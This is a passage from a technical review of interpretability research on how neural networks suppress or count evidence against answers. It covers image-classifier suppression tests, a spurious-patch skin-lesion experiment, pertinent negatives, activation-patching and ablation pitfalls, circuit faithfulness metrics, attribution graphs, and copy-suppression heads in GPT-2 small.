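|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches show that covering a corner and creating unnatural edges has only a small effect. The least activating patches lowered the average far more, and the difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19 and for 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50.

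They also tested an earlier method, by Mu and Andreas, that describes neurons with logical formulas such as "x and not z". Patches showing the "not z" concepts lowered VGG19's average only slightly, from 2.53 with random patches to 2.51. The method selects concepts that do not overlap with the neuron's activity, and such concepts may have no effect on the neuron.

The averages in the table may overstate the suppression. With patches of 64 × 64 pixels, VGG19's average fell to −0.38, so the averages must include negative values taken before ReLU. A patch can therefore lower the average by producing a very negative value in its own corner, without weakening the channel's response to the rest of the photograph. ReLU would set that value to zero before it reached later layers.

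A test on the model's predictions avoids this problem. For every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. This changed the prediction 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses a dog channel may show part of a monkey, which is positive evidence for "monkey". When the patches could only lower activations, the rates were 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Suppression alone therefore changed about one prediction in twenty beyond what random patches did, and most of the 84% seems to have come from new evidence for other classes. The effect of all suppression in the network could be larger, since the test targeted only one channel per photograph.

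The suppressing patches often came from similar classes. For example, images of Leonbergers, a large dog breed, suppressed a channel that was important for recognising Border collies. Such suppression would help tell similar breeds apart. The examples are only suggestive, though, because Hesse and colleagues hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches for each channel. The other patches showed that some channels respond to several unrelated absences.

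Non-target attribution takes a lot of compute with 1,000 classes, so Hesse and colleagues also tried it on only the images that the least activating patches came from. The total negative attribution averaged 178 for these images and 112 for random ones, so even images not chosen for their suppressing content get a lot of negative attribution. The researchers suggest that some of this is real suppression and some is noise.

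### A skin-cancer classifier that relied on a missing patch

In ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions. A classifier may learn to rely on the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding an artificial patch to every benign training photograph and to none of the malignant ones.

They then trained three versions of a classifier. The first had no correction. The second paid a penalty during training whenever the patch received attribution, positive or negative, for the benign logit. This is an existing way of discouraging a model from using a misleading clue. The third also paid a penalty for the patch's attribution to the malignant logit on the same photographs. The table gives the share of test photographs that each version classified correctly, averaged over five runs:

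| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Penalty for the benign logit | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Penalty for both logits | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

The second version averaged 77% accuracy on photographs without patches, close to the 81% of a model trained on unbiased data, but it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was present. It still treated the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant", though it had mostly stopped treating the patch as evidence for "benign". Someone who tested it only on photographs without patches would probably conclude that the penalty had worked.

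The third version matched the unbiased model's 81% accuracy on photographs without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed the bias. This seems too generous, because adding a patch still halved the accuracy on malignant lesions to 43%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

In a model with two classes, explaining the logit difference would also have revealed the problem. In the second version, the patch's score was near zero for the benign logit and negative for the malignant one, so its score for benign minus malignant was positive. The penalty missed this effect because it covered only one of the two logits that determine the prediction.

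The third version also did best when only half of the training photographs followed the biased pattern. On test photographs with the pattern reversed, average accuracy was 41% with no penalty, 46% with one and 64% with both. However, Hesse and colleagues chose the penalties' strength by checking performance on unbiased photographs, which people with a biased dataset may not have.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Nobody can add a snout to a photograph, or remove one, without changing something else, so real experiments only approximate the comparison in the definition. A negative non-target score does not by itself prove suppression, because a network whose activation functions let negative values through may represent a concept's presence with a strongly negative activation. All the experiments used image classifiers, and they suggest trying non-target attribution on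 language models, where features that stay inactive raise a similar difficulty.

### Pertinent negatives

An older approach looks for the smallest addition to the input that would change the answer. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call such an addition a pertinent negative, a term from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. Similarly, their method explained why a network read a handwritten digit as a 3 by finding that adding a short horizontal line at the top would have turned it into a 5.

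The method searches for an addition δ that minimises

c × max(score of the original class − highest score of any other class, −κ) + β × (sum of δ) + (sum of δ²)

The first term falls as another class's score approaches and then exceeds the original class's, and stops falling once that score is higher by κ. The second and third terms keep the addition small. An optional fourth term penalises images that look unlike the training data.

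A pertinent negative is a feature whose absence supports the answer, whereas a feature with a negative attribution counts against it. In one handwritten 4, layer-wise relevance propagation gave a negative score to a small curve present at the top of the digit, which made it look less like a 4. The pertinent negative was a missing horizontal line that would have made the digit a 9.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also trained a network to rate the risk of fraud in a company's invoices, and asked experts to assess the explanations for 45 of them. The experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties, and the experts agreed that the company would otherwise have blocked the invoice. This shows that the explanations made sense to people who knew the subject, but it doesn't show how the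 network computed its answer. Adding the pertinent negatives changed the network's answer every time because the search accepts only additions that change it.

*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, which only has to change the answer. A pertinent negative therefore need not inhibit anything. Suppose a digit classifier's logits for 3 and 5 are 10 and 7. If adding a line to the image raises the logit for 5 to 12, the line is a pertinent negative even if the logit for 3 stays at 10. A line that only lowers the logit for 3 from 10 to 8 inhibits it, but is not a pertinent negative because 3 still has the higher logit.

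The method also requires a definition of what counts as adding something. In images of handwritten digits, black means nothing is there, so any brighter pixel is an addition. Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels in natural photographs can carry meaning, which makes it unclear whether a model relies on the presence of black or on the absence of a concept. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues had suggested treating the most common pixel value as "nothing".

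In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), some of the same researchers later noted that such definitions can fail when an object is darker than its background, because brightening its pixels can make it disappear but would still count as an addition. They therefore define addition in terms of named concepts. For photographs of faces, they trained 11 classifiers to detect attributes such as makeup, a fringe or high cheekbones. The search then uses an image generator to find a realistic face that the original model classifies differently. It discourages any decrease in the attribute scores and keeps the number of increases small. In one case, the model classified a face as "not smiling" partly because it lacked high cheekbones.

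These explanations are easier to understand, but they depend on the extra classifiers. The oval-face classifier was right only 63.7% of the time, and the absence of an oval face appears in two of the five main examples. In another example, the new face had lost its fringe, so the search had removed something as well as adding to the face.

### Why ReLU makes inhibition hard to picture

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that the images that give a neuron its most negative value before ReLU can mislead us about what inhibits it. Their reason is that ReLU sets every negative value to zero, which erases the difference between those images and any others that leave the neuron off. They think negative weights serve to stop a neuron from responding when it otherwise would. For instance, a banana detector needs some way of not responding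 to a duck's bill.

They therefore look for maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same feature. An example with made-up numbers shows why these are more informative:

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Value before ReLU | Output | Output without the inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly inhibiting | 0 | 7 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
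| Tense | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 | 6 |

All three images produce the same output, but inhibition affects that output only for the tense image. The strongly inhibiting image has the lowest value before ReLU, yet removing its inhibition would not change the output.

To measure excitation and inhibition, Hamblin and colleagues multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the feature with respect to it. The positive products add up to the excitation and the negative ones to the inhibition. This makes sense only if all the products together add up to roughly the feature's value. In tests on the logits of several image classifiers, the sum correlated almost perfectly with the logit for most internal layers, but much less when they started from the pixels. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step in many networks, also weakened the correlation.

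One feature that Hamblin and colleagues studied responds to curves in a particular orientation. Some of its tense images contained a curve in that orientation in one place and a curve facing the other way elsewhere. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place, so a heatmap could not separate them. For these, they generated two new images, one that reproduced the exciting activations and one that reproduced the inhibiting ones.

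A tense image may still be irrelevant to the feature. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Reading out one feature then involves cancelling interference from others. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs, which takes 12 hidden neurons to do exactly. In networks with fewer hidden neurons, an input often both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Something similar may happen in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In its deeper layers, the same images tended to be tense for many features, and some were among the 100 most tense images for at least 15 of the 20 features sampled.

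### How well people understand inhibition and signed scores

Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether people can use what excites a feature to infer what inhibits it. They showed 48 participants six images that strongly activated a feature in InceptionV1. The participants then had to pick from nine new images, choosing first the one that activated the feature most and then the one that inhibited it most.

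Participants were good at finding the activating image for features in early, middle and late layers, but they were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer than in the other two. There, the inhibiting image is often roughly the activating one with its colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In later layers, the two images seem visibly unrelated. Participants never saw examples of inhibiting images before the task, so the experiment does not show whether people would understand a map that displayed the inhibition directly.

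*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) tested signed explanations of text by asking people to spot fake hotel reviews. After a short tutorial, participants judged about 60% of reviews correctly without help. Highlighting the ten most important words in a single colour made no significant difference. Accuracy rose to about 70% when words the model associated with genuine reviews were highlighted in green and words it associated with fake ones in red. Also showing the model's prediction gave no significant further improvement, perhaps because participants could already guess it from the balance of colours.

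The signs helped people reach the right answer but did not explain it. In a smaller study with interviews, all 12 participants who saw highlighted examples were confused about why the words had their colours, and they made up reasons to help them remember the colours.

A word's sign is sometimes the opposite of what people expect. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, found that in reviews of car products, the word "fit" counted towards a negative verdict. Satisfied customers rarely mention that a part fits, because they take it for granted, so the word's absence is weak evidence of satisfaction. In an experiment with 300 people, those who saw a pie chart of how often such a word occurred in positive and negative reviews could identify its sign correctly, but they did not find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Example reviews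 and common phrases containing the word helped participants explain the association.

Studies of SHAP are also discouraging. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found in its first experiment that people's accuracy did not change significantly after they saw SHAP values. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants said that SHAP's charts of contributions to each class were very confusing, even though they scored higher on one of the tasks. Neither result isolates the effect of the attributions' signs.

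Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a different way of presenting negative evidence. Participants had to decide whether a house's price was low, medium or high. For each option, a feature's weight of evidence was

log [probability of the feature's value if the option is true / probability of that value if it is false]

This measure can score an absence directly, because "no fireplace" is a value like any other. If 20% of expensive houses and 60% of other houses had no fireplace, "no fireplace" would have a weight of log(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1, for "high".

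In an experiment with 302 people, one group saw the evidence for and against all three options, but not the model's prediction. Another group saw the prediction and the evidence for that option only. When the model was wrong, the first group agreed with it 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the second group. The first group also made better judgements overall, by a measure that takes confidence into account. But when the model was right, the first group disagreed with it more often, 24% of the time compared with 18%.

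People who saw all the evidence could still be misled by it. In a follow-up study, one house had strong negative evidence against "high" and only positive evidence for "medium". Everyone who saw the evidence for all three options chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

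## Which interventions show that a component really inhibits?

If a component inhibits an answer, removing it should raise the answer's logit, and adding more of it should lower the logit. Researchers can test both predictions by changing the component and rerunning the model. The result depends on what they put in the component's place, which other parts of the model they allow to respond, and how they measure the output, and any of these choices can reverse the sign of the effect.

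A component may inhibit an output even if removing it doesn't raise that output. Suppose components q and r both inhibit a neuron that computes max(0, 1 − 2q − 2r), and both equal 1. Removing either one leaves the neuron at 0 because the other still keeps it off. Removing both raises it to 1. Measuring the neuron before ReLU avoids this problem, since removing q raises that value from −3 to −1. Later components may also compensate for a removal (self-repair), so the answer's logit may barely change even though the removed component was lowering it.

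### Direct and total effects

A component can affect a logit directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) separates these effects, following the causality researcher Judea Pearl. The direct effect is the component's isolated contribution to the output, and the indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

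The two can have opposite signs. Suppose component A subtracts its activation from a logit and also activates component B, which adds three times its own activation. If B's activation always equals A's, removing A has these results:

| Run | A | B | Logit (3B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A removed, B kept at 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A while holding B at 1 raises the logit by 1, so A's direct effect is inhibitory. If B is allowed to change, removing A lowers the logit by 2, so A's total effect supports the answer. A's indirect effect through B is therefore +3.

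To measure a direct effect in a language model, researchers change what the component adds to the final sum but give every later component the original value. This isolates how much the component's own output raises or lowers the answer's score. To support the claim that the model counted something against its answer, researchers need to measure the total effect, because the claim is about what the model would have done otherwise. A negative head has a negative direct effect by definition, but its total effect could be positive, negative or close to zero.

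If A and B interact, A's direct effect also depends on the value B is held at. For example, if the logit is −A × B and A is 1, removing A raises the logit by 1 when B is held at 1 but has no effect when B is held at 0.

### When "inhibitory" links are supportive

Some papers use "inhibitory" to describe the effect of ablating a component rather than the effect of the component itself. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) does this in its study of Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells.

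In the main experiment, Kendiukhov set each of 120 sparse features in Geneformer to zero, one at a time, and measured the features in all later layers. He did this for 200 cells and computed

change = activation after ablation − activation before ablation

The paper counts a link between two features as significant if the average change was more than half a standard deviation and had the same sign in over 70% of cells. It found 52,116 such links and calls 80.1% of them inhibitory because their sign was negative. It defines a negative sign as meaning that "ablating a source feature reduces downstream feature activations".

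If inhibition means that removing the source raises the target, these links are supportive, because removing the source lowered the target. The inhibitory links are the other 20% or so, which the paper calls excitatory.

The paper states its convention and interprets the results correctly. It concludes that most features carry information that later features need, and it attributes the 20% to disinhibition, the release of features from suppression. It also describes an early DNA-repair feature as driving a later DNA-damage feature, although that link has a negative sign. But someone who reads only the phrase "inhibitory dominance" in the title could wrongly conclude that most features suppress one another.

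The comparison between the two networks is easy to misread because Kendiukhov treats a lower "inhibitory" percentage as a sign of more inhibition in the usual sense. Only 65.5% of the links in scGPT were "inhibitory", a lower share than in Geneformer, so on this reading scGPT's features suppress each other more often.

Even the 20% may include cases that are not inhibition. The autoencoders in this study keep only the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero. If an ablation weakens one of these 32 enough, the next strongest feature takes its place and seems to have been released from suppression, though nothing in the model was suppressing it. The 120 source features were also the ones with the clearest biological labels, so the percentages may not hold for other features.

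### What to put in the component's place

An ablation can replace a component's value with zero, an average or a value from another input (a resampled value). As with input baselines, the choice of replacement can change the sign of the result.

Suppose an answer's logit is 10 − a, where a is the activation of an inhibitor. On the prompt of interest, a is 4, while its average over many prompts is 6.

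| Replacement | Activation | Logit | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 → 0 | 6 → 10 | Inhibits |
| Average | 4 → 6 | 6 → 4 | Supports |
| Value from a prompt where a = 1 | 4 → 1 | 6 → 9 | Inhibits |
| Value from a prompt where a = 7 | 4 → 7 | 6 → 3 | Supports |

The component is an inhibitor in every row. In the second and fourth rows, the "removal" strengthened the inhibition because the replacement activation was higher than the component's own activation on this prompt. Dividing the change in the logit by the change in the activation accounts for which way the activation moved, and gives −1 in every row. An attention head's output is a vector, so one must first choose a direction along which to measure whether it increased or decreased.

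Each replacement can also create an effect that would not occur in normal use. Suppose a component's activation is always between 8 and 12, and a later neuron adds max(0, 5 − a) to the answer's logit, where a is that activation. Setting the component to zero raises the logit by 5. The component does inhibit in a sense, because it keeps the neuron off, but it does so for every input, so it can't explain why the model gave this answer and not another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that setting activations to zero may put them outside their normal range. The problem is smaller for sparse features, which are inactive on most inputs.

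A component's average may be a value it never takes. Suppose a component's activation a is +1 or −1 equally often, and a later layer subtracts a² from the logit. Replacing a with its average of 0 raises the logit by 1, but replacing it with its value from any real input doesn't change the logit.

Resampled values avoid this problem. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, uses them for this reason. However, a resampled value brings in information from the other input. For example, a head might write nothing for "The Eiffel Tower is in" but add 2 to the logit of "Rome" for "The Colosseum is in". Copying its value from the second prompt into the first would lower the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by 2, so the head would seem to have supported "Paris". Measuring the two logits separately would show that only the one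 for "Rome" had changed.

### Activation patching

Copying activations between runs in this way is called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a version with three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
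3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its saved activation from the clean run.

If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the component's score is

(LD in run 3 − LD in run 2) / (LD in run 1 − LD in run 2)

A score of 1 means that restoring this component alone recovers the full clean logit difference. A negative score means that restoring it moves the output further from "Paris", as we would expect from an inhibitor.

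This version tests the effect of adding a component's clean activation. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests the effect of removing the clean one. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, calls the first "denoising" and treats it as a test of sufficiency, and calls the second "noising" and treats it as a test of necessity. A claim of inhibition predicts the sign of both results, so both tests are worth running.

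The way a researcher corrupts the prompt can reverse the sign of a component's measured effect. Zhang and Nanda tested the language model GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" by either replacing it with "Mary" or adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. With noise, an attention head in the first layer appeared to hurt the model's performance, but replacing the name did not produce this result. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that the head helps by detecting that a name has occurred twice. Its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under the noise, so the experiment was probably measuring a head that no longer worked normally.

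### Why probability can hide an inhibitor

Wang and colleagues also found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by replacing the name, they detected both heads using the logit difference but only one using the probability of the correct name.

The head was missed because a probability can't fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring an inhibitor could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which here meant a fall of at least 0.027. Restoring the missed head lowered the probability by 0.022, most of the way to zero.

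When a stronger corruption replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability was about 0.0005. Measuring probability then detected neither head, while measuring the logit difference still detected both. Probability has a similar limit at the top of the scale, where removing an inhibitor can raise an answer's probability of 0.99 by at most 0.01.

Two more papers recommend measures based on logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that, after softmax, a component that pushes an answer's logit below average may look the same as one that does nothing, because both probabilities are close to zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) prefers continuous measures that are linear in the logits for finding important components. It accepts that accuracy can suit a final check, since we sometimes care about whether the model gets the answer right.

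The logit difference can also hide inhibition. Equal changes to both logits cancel out, which Zhang and Nanda count as an advantage because a head that promotes every name doesn't help choose the right one. But the difference also can't distinguish a component that raises the logit for "Mary" from one that lowers the logit for "John". *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning* points out that some components support the correct option by lowering the wrong ones. Such a component inhibits a wrong answer rather than the answer under study, so researchers should report each logit as well as the difference.

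A component that an intervention fails to detect may still matter. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and measured the effect by logit difference, they found only one of the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. They found all three with almost every version of the method when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

### The gradient shortcut

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If m is the measure of the output, a the component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the other prompt, Mueller and colleagues use

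estimated effect = (a − a′) × slope of m with respect to the component

A negative estimate suggests that the component's activation lowered m compared with its activation on the other prompt. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a′ − a instead, so an inhibitor has a positive score in that paper.

The estimate assumes that the output changes along a straight line as a moves to a′. Suppose the measure actually changes by −t + 3t² when the component has moved a fraction t of the way. The slope at the start is −1, so the estimated change is −1, but at t = 1 the true change is +2. A second-order correction adds half the curvature, which is 3, and gives the right answer. (It is exact here only because the curve is a parabola.)

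A second source of error is cancellation between direct and indirect effects, which *AtP* (2024) identifies as a cause of missed components. Suppose a component's direct effect is −5 and its indirect effect is +5.4, for a total of +0.4. If the gradient underestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is −0.14, so a supportive component looks inhibitory.

In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only about 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. In one case the paper examined closely, the curve flattened as the component's activation changed, so the initial slope exaggerated the effect.

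Newer work tries to find and correct the worst errors. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching* found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, which suggests measuring a few components exactly and using gradients for the rest. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses a warning score to decide which components need a second-order correction. The score flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M and 19% in Gemma-2-2B, and correcting them reduced the median error by 10% and 30% respectively. That may be enough to improve a shortlist, but anyone making a claim about one component can run the exact test.

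### Scoring a whole circuit

A circuit is a set of components, and connections between them, that carries out a task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep it intact and replace everything outside it. Mueller and colleagues then compute its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m of circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of full model − m with everything replaced)

Here m is the logit difference. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does.

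Mueller and colleagues point out that people have used this number for two different purposes, to find the components that help with a task and to find everything that affects it. Their benchmark therefore has two measures, both computed over circuits of many sizes:

- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, so it rewards components that raise performance.
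- The circuit-model distance is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. Zero is best, so it rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including the parts that lower performance.

Suppose the logit difference is 0 when everything is replaced, and a model's supportive components add 6 to it while its inhibitory ones subtract 2, for a total of 4. A circuit with only the supportive components has a faithfulness of 6/4 = 1.5. This is an excellent score on the first measure, but the extra 0.5 counts as an error on the second. Mueller and colleagues choose the connections with the highest signed scores to do well on the first measure, and those with the largest absolute scores to do well on the second.

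Faithfulness is often well above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a performance ratio of 3.20 for one method on the name-completion task in Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over circuit sizes, the method's circuits favored the correct name about three times as strongly as the full model did, relative to the same starting point. Components outside the circuits must therefore have been weakening that preference in the full model, but the ratio does not identify which ones.

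A small circuit-model distance does not show that a circuit contains all the inhibitors either. In the example above, a circuit could leave out supportive components worth 2 and all the inhibitors, worth −2, and still have a faithfulness of 1. Arora and colleagues also test completeness by replacing the circuit itself and checking that the rest of the model no longer prefers the answer. This circuit would pass that test too, because the parts it left out cancel each other.

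The benchmark also shows how much replacement values matter. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, the circuit-model distance was 0.03 when attribution patching used values from matched prompts and 0.29 when it used averages. Part of this gap is to be expected, since the final test also used values from matched prompts.

Exact patching of single connections did not always perform best. On the same task, its distance was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

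A connection's sign can also vary between prompts for the same task. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and discarded connections whose sign was unstable. They filled a fixed share of each circuit with the strongest positive connections and chose the rest by absolute size. Their circuits were generally among the closest to the full model, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 their distance from it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for a standard method. Discarding unstable connections makes sense for describing the task as a whole, but a discarded connection may still be a real inhibitor on some prompts.

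### How well attribution graphs predict interventions

An attribution graph shows how active sparse features influence one another and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs by training a second network to imitate the parts of a language model that process each token separately. They then compute the strength of each link as

link strength = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

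The links into a feature add up to its value before the activation function, so a negative link means the source lowers the target's value. In one example, the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and features related to basketball have negative links to the logit for "football".

These links describe a simplified copy of the model in which the attention patterns stay fixed. To test whether they predict what happens in the real model, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the features downstream. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the effect of removing it was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which others. However, the correlation was calculated from the sizes of the influence and the effect, without their signs,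 so reversing every sign in the graphs would have given the same result.

A second test compared how the internal states of the simplified copy and the real model changed after the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Agreement fell considerably over more layers. Cosine similarity takes signs into account, but it summarizes the change across the whole internal state, so a high value does not confirm any particular negative link.

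Ameisen and colleagues also tested individual graphs by steering features. They warn that the direct links are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in these experiments, because the experiments fix the attention patterns just as the graphs do. The informative tests are of indirect effects, such as whether suppressing A lowers C when the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C.

To change the model's output, they often had to go beyond removing features and set them to negative multiples of their original activations. One feature had an effect only at −5 times its original activation. A sparse feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so this shows how the model responds to an artificial push in the opposite direction, which may differ from its response to the feature's absence. They also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for checking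 whether a mechanism exists, but they make the results less useful for estimating how strongly a feature inhibits something in normal use.

### A test procedure

To test whether a component inhibits an answer, one can proceed as follows:

1. Use gradients or an attribution graph to find candidates, and write down the order of subtraction so that the meaning of a negative number is clear.
2. Replace the component's activation with its value from a closely matched prompt where it is less active. Let the rest of the model respond, and check whether the answer's logit rises.
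3. Repeat this with the average and with zero. If the sign changes, check whether the replacement made the component stronger or moved it outside its normal range.
4. Restore or strengthen the component in a run where it was weak, staying within the range seen on real inputs. The answer's logit should fall.
5. Record the logits of the answer and its main rival separately, along with their difference.
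6. Repeat the removal with later components kept at their original values. If the logit rises now but did not in step 2, the component inhibits the answer directly but not in total.
7. Run the tests on many prompts and on randomly chosen components of the same kind, and report how often each sign occurs.

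## What are attention heads that push against the right answer doing?

The best-understood of these heads lower the logit of whatever token the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. Such copying is often a mistake, so these heads improve the model's predictions on average. But when the right answer appears earlier in the text, they lower its logit too. On a task where the answer always appears earlier, they seem to make the model worse.

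### Two heads that lower the right name

The puzzle comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the name-completion task that Zhang and Nanda later used. The right completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of these sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

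To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing three of the heads this way greatly reduced the logit difference. These name mover heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head), attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Replacing head 10.7 or head 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These heads, which Wang and colleagues call negative name mover heads, also attend to the names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model "hedge", since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

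These heads lower the right answer, and their role is easy to get backwards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, recalling this circuit from memory, labels head 10.7 a "subject suppressor", which would mean it lowers "John" and helps the model. Other heads in the circuit do work against "John", by making the name movers attend to it less.

### Copy suppression

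McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They found that it mainly does one thing, in three steps. Take the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict that the next word is "love", because "love" has just appeared.
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love".

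The right answer, "war", benefits even though the head does nothing to its logit. With made-up numbers:

| Next word | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 5 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.24 |
| war | 4 | 0.26 | 4 | 0.67 |
| peace | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.09 |

If we explained the logit of "war", the head would score zero, although it more than doubles the word's probability.

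Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. One set of weights determines which tokens a head attends to, and another determines what it writes when it does, so researchers can study each without running the model on any text. McDougall and colleagues calculated what head 10.7 would write if it attended to each token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most strongly if the model were predicting each token. For 95.7% of tokens, it was the predicted token itself.

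Weights alone don't show how a head behaves on real text, so they also ran an ablation. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression. Of the tokens it attended to, they kept only the 5% that the model most expected to come next, and for each of these they kept only the part of the output that lowered that token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

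effect explained = 1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (average divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% on the texts where removing the head mattered most. This is strong evidence about what the head does. But the ablation keeps the head's actual attention to the remaining tokens, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head suppresses a token in a given sentence, which McDougall and colleagues acknowledge they can't predict.

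### Why a useful head lowers a right answer

In the two-name task, "Mary" meets both conditions for copy suppression because it appears earlier in the sentence and the name movers are predicting it. So head 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary" just as it does for "love", though not by enough to change the model's top prediction. This doesn't mean that the model has computed any evidence against "Mary".

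On ordinary text, the same behaviour often corrects a mistake. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of cases where the head most improved the model's predictions, and found copy suppression in 80% of the sample. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the probability of a second "Adobe", which makes the right word, "passwords", more likely.

A head that lowers the probability of right answers can even reduce a model's average loss. The loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives a copied token a probability of 0.99 and its only rival 0.01, but copying is right 90% of the time. Its average loss is about 0.47. If a head lowers the copied token's probability to 0.90, the average loss falls to about 0.33. The head makes the right answer less likely in 90% of cases, but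 this adds less loss than the head removes in the other 10%.

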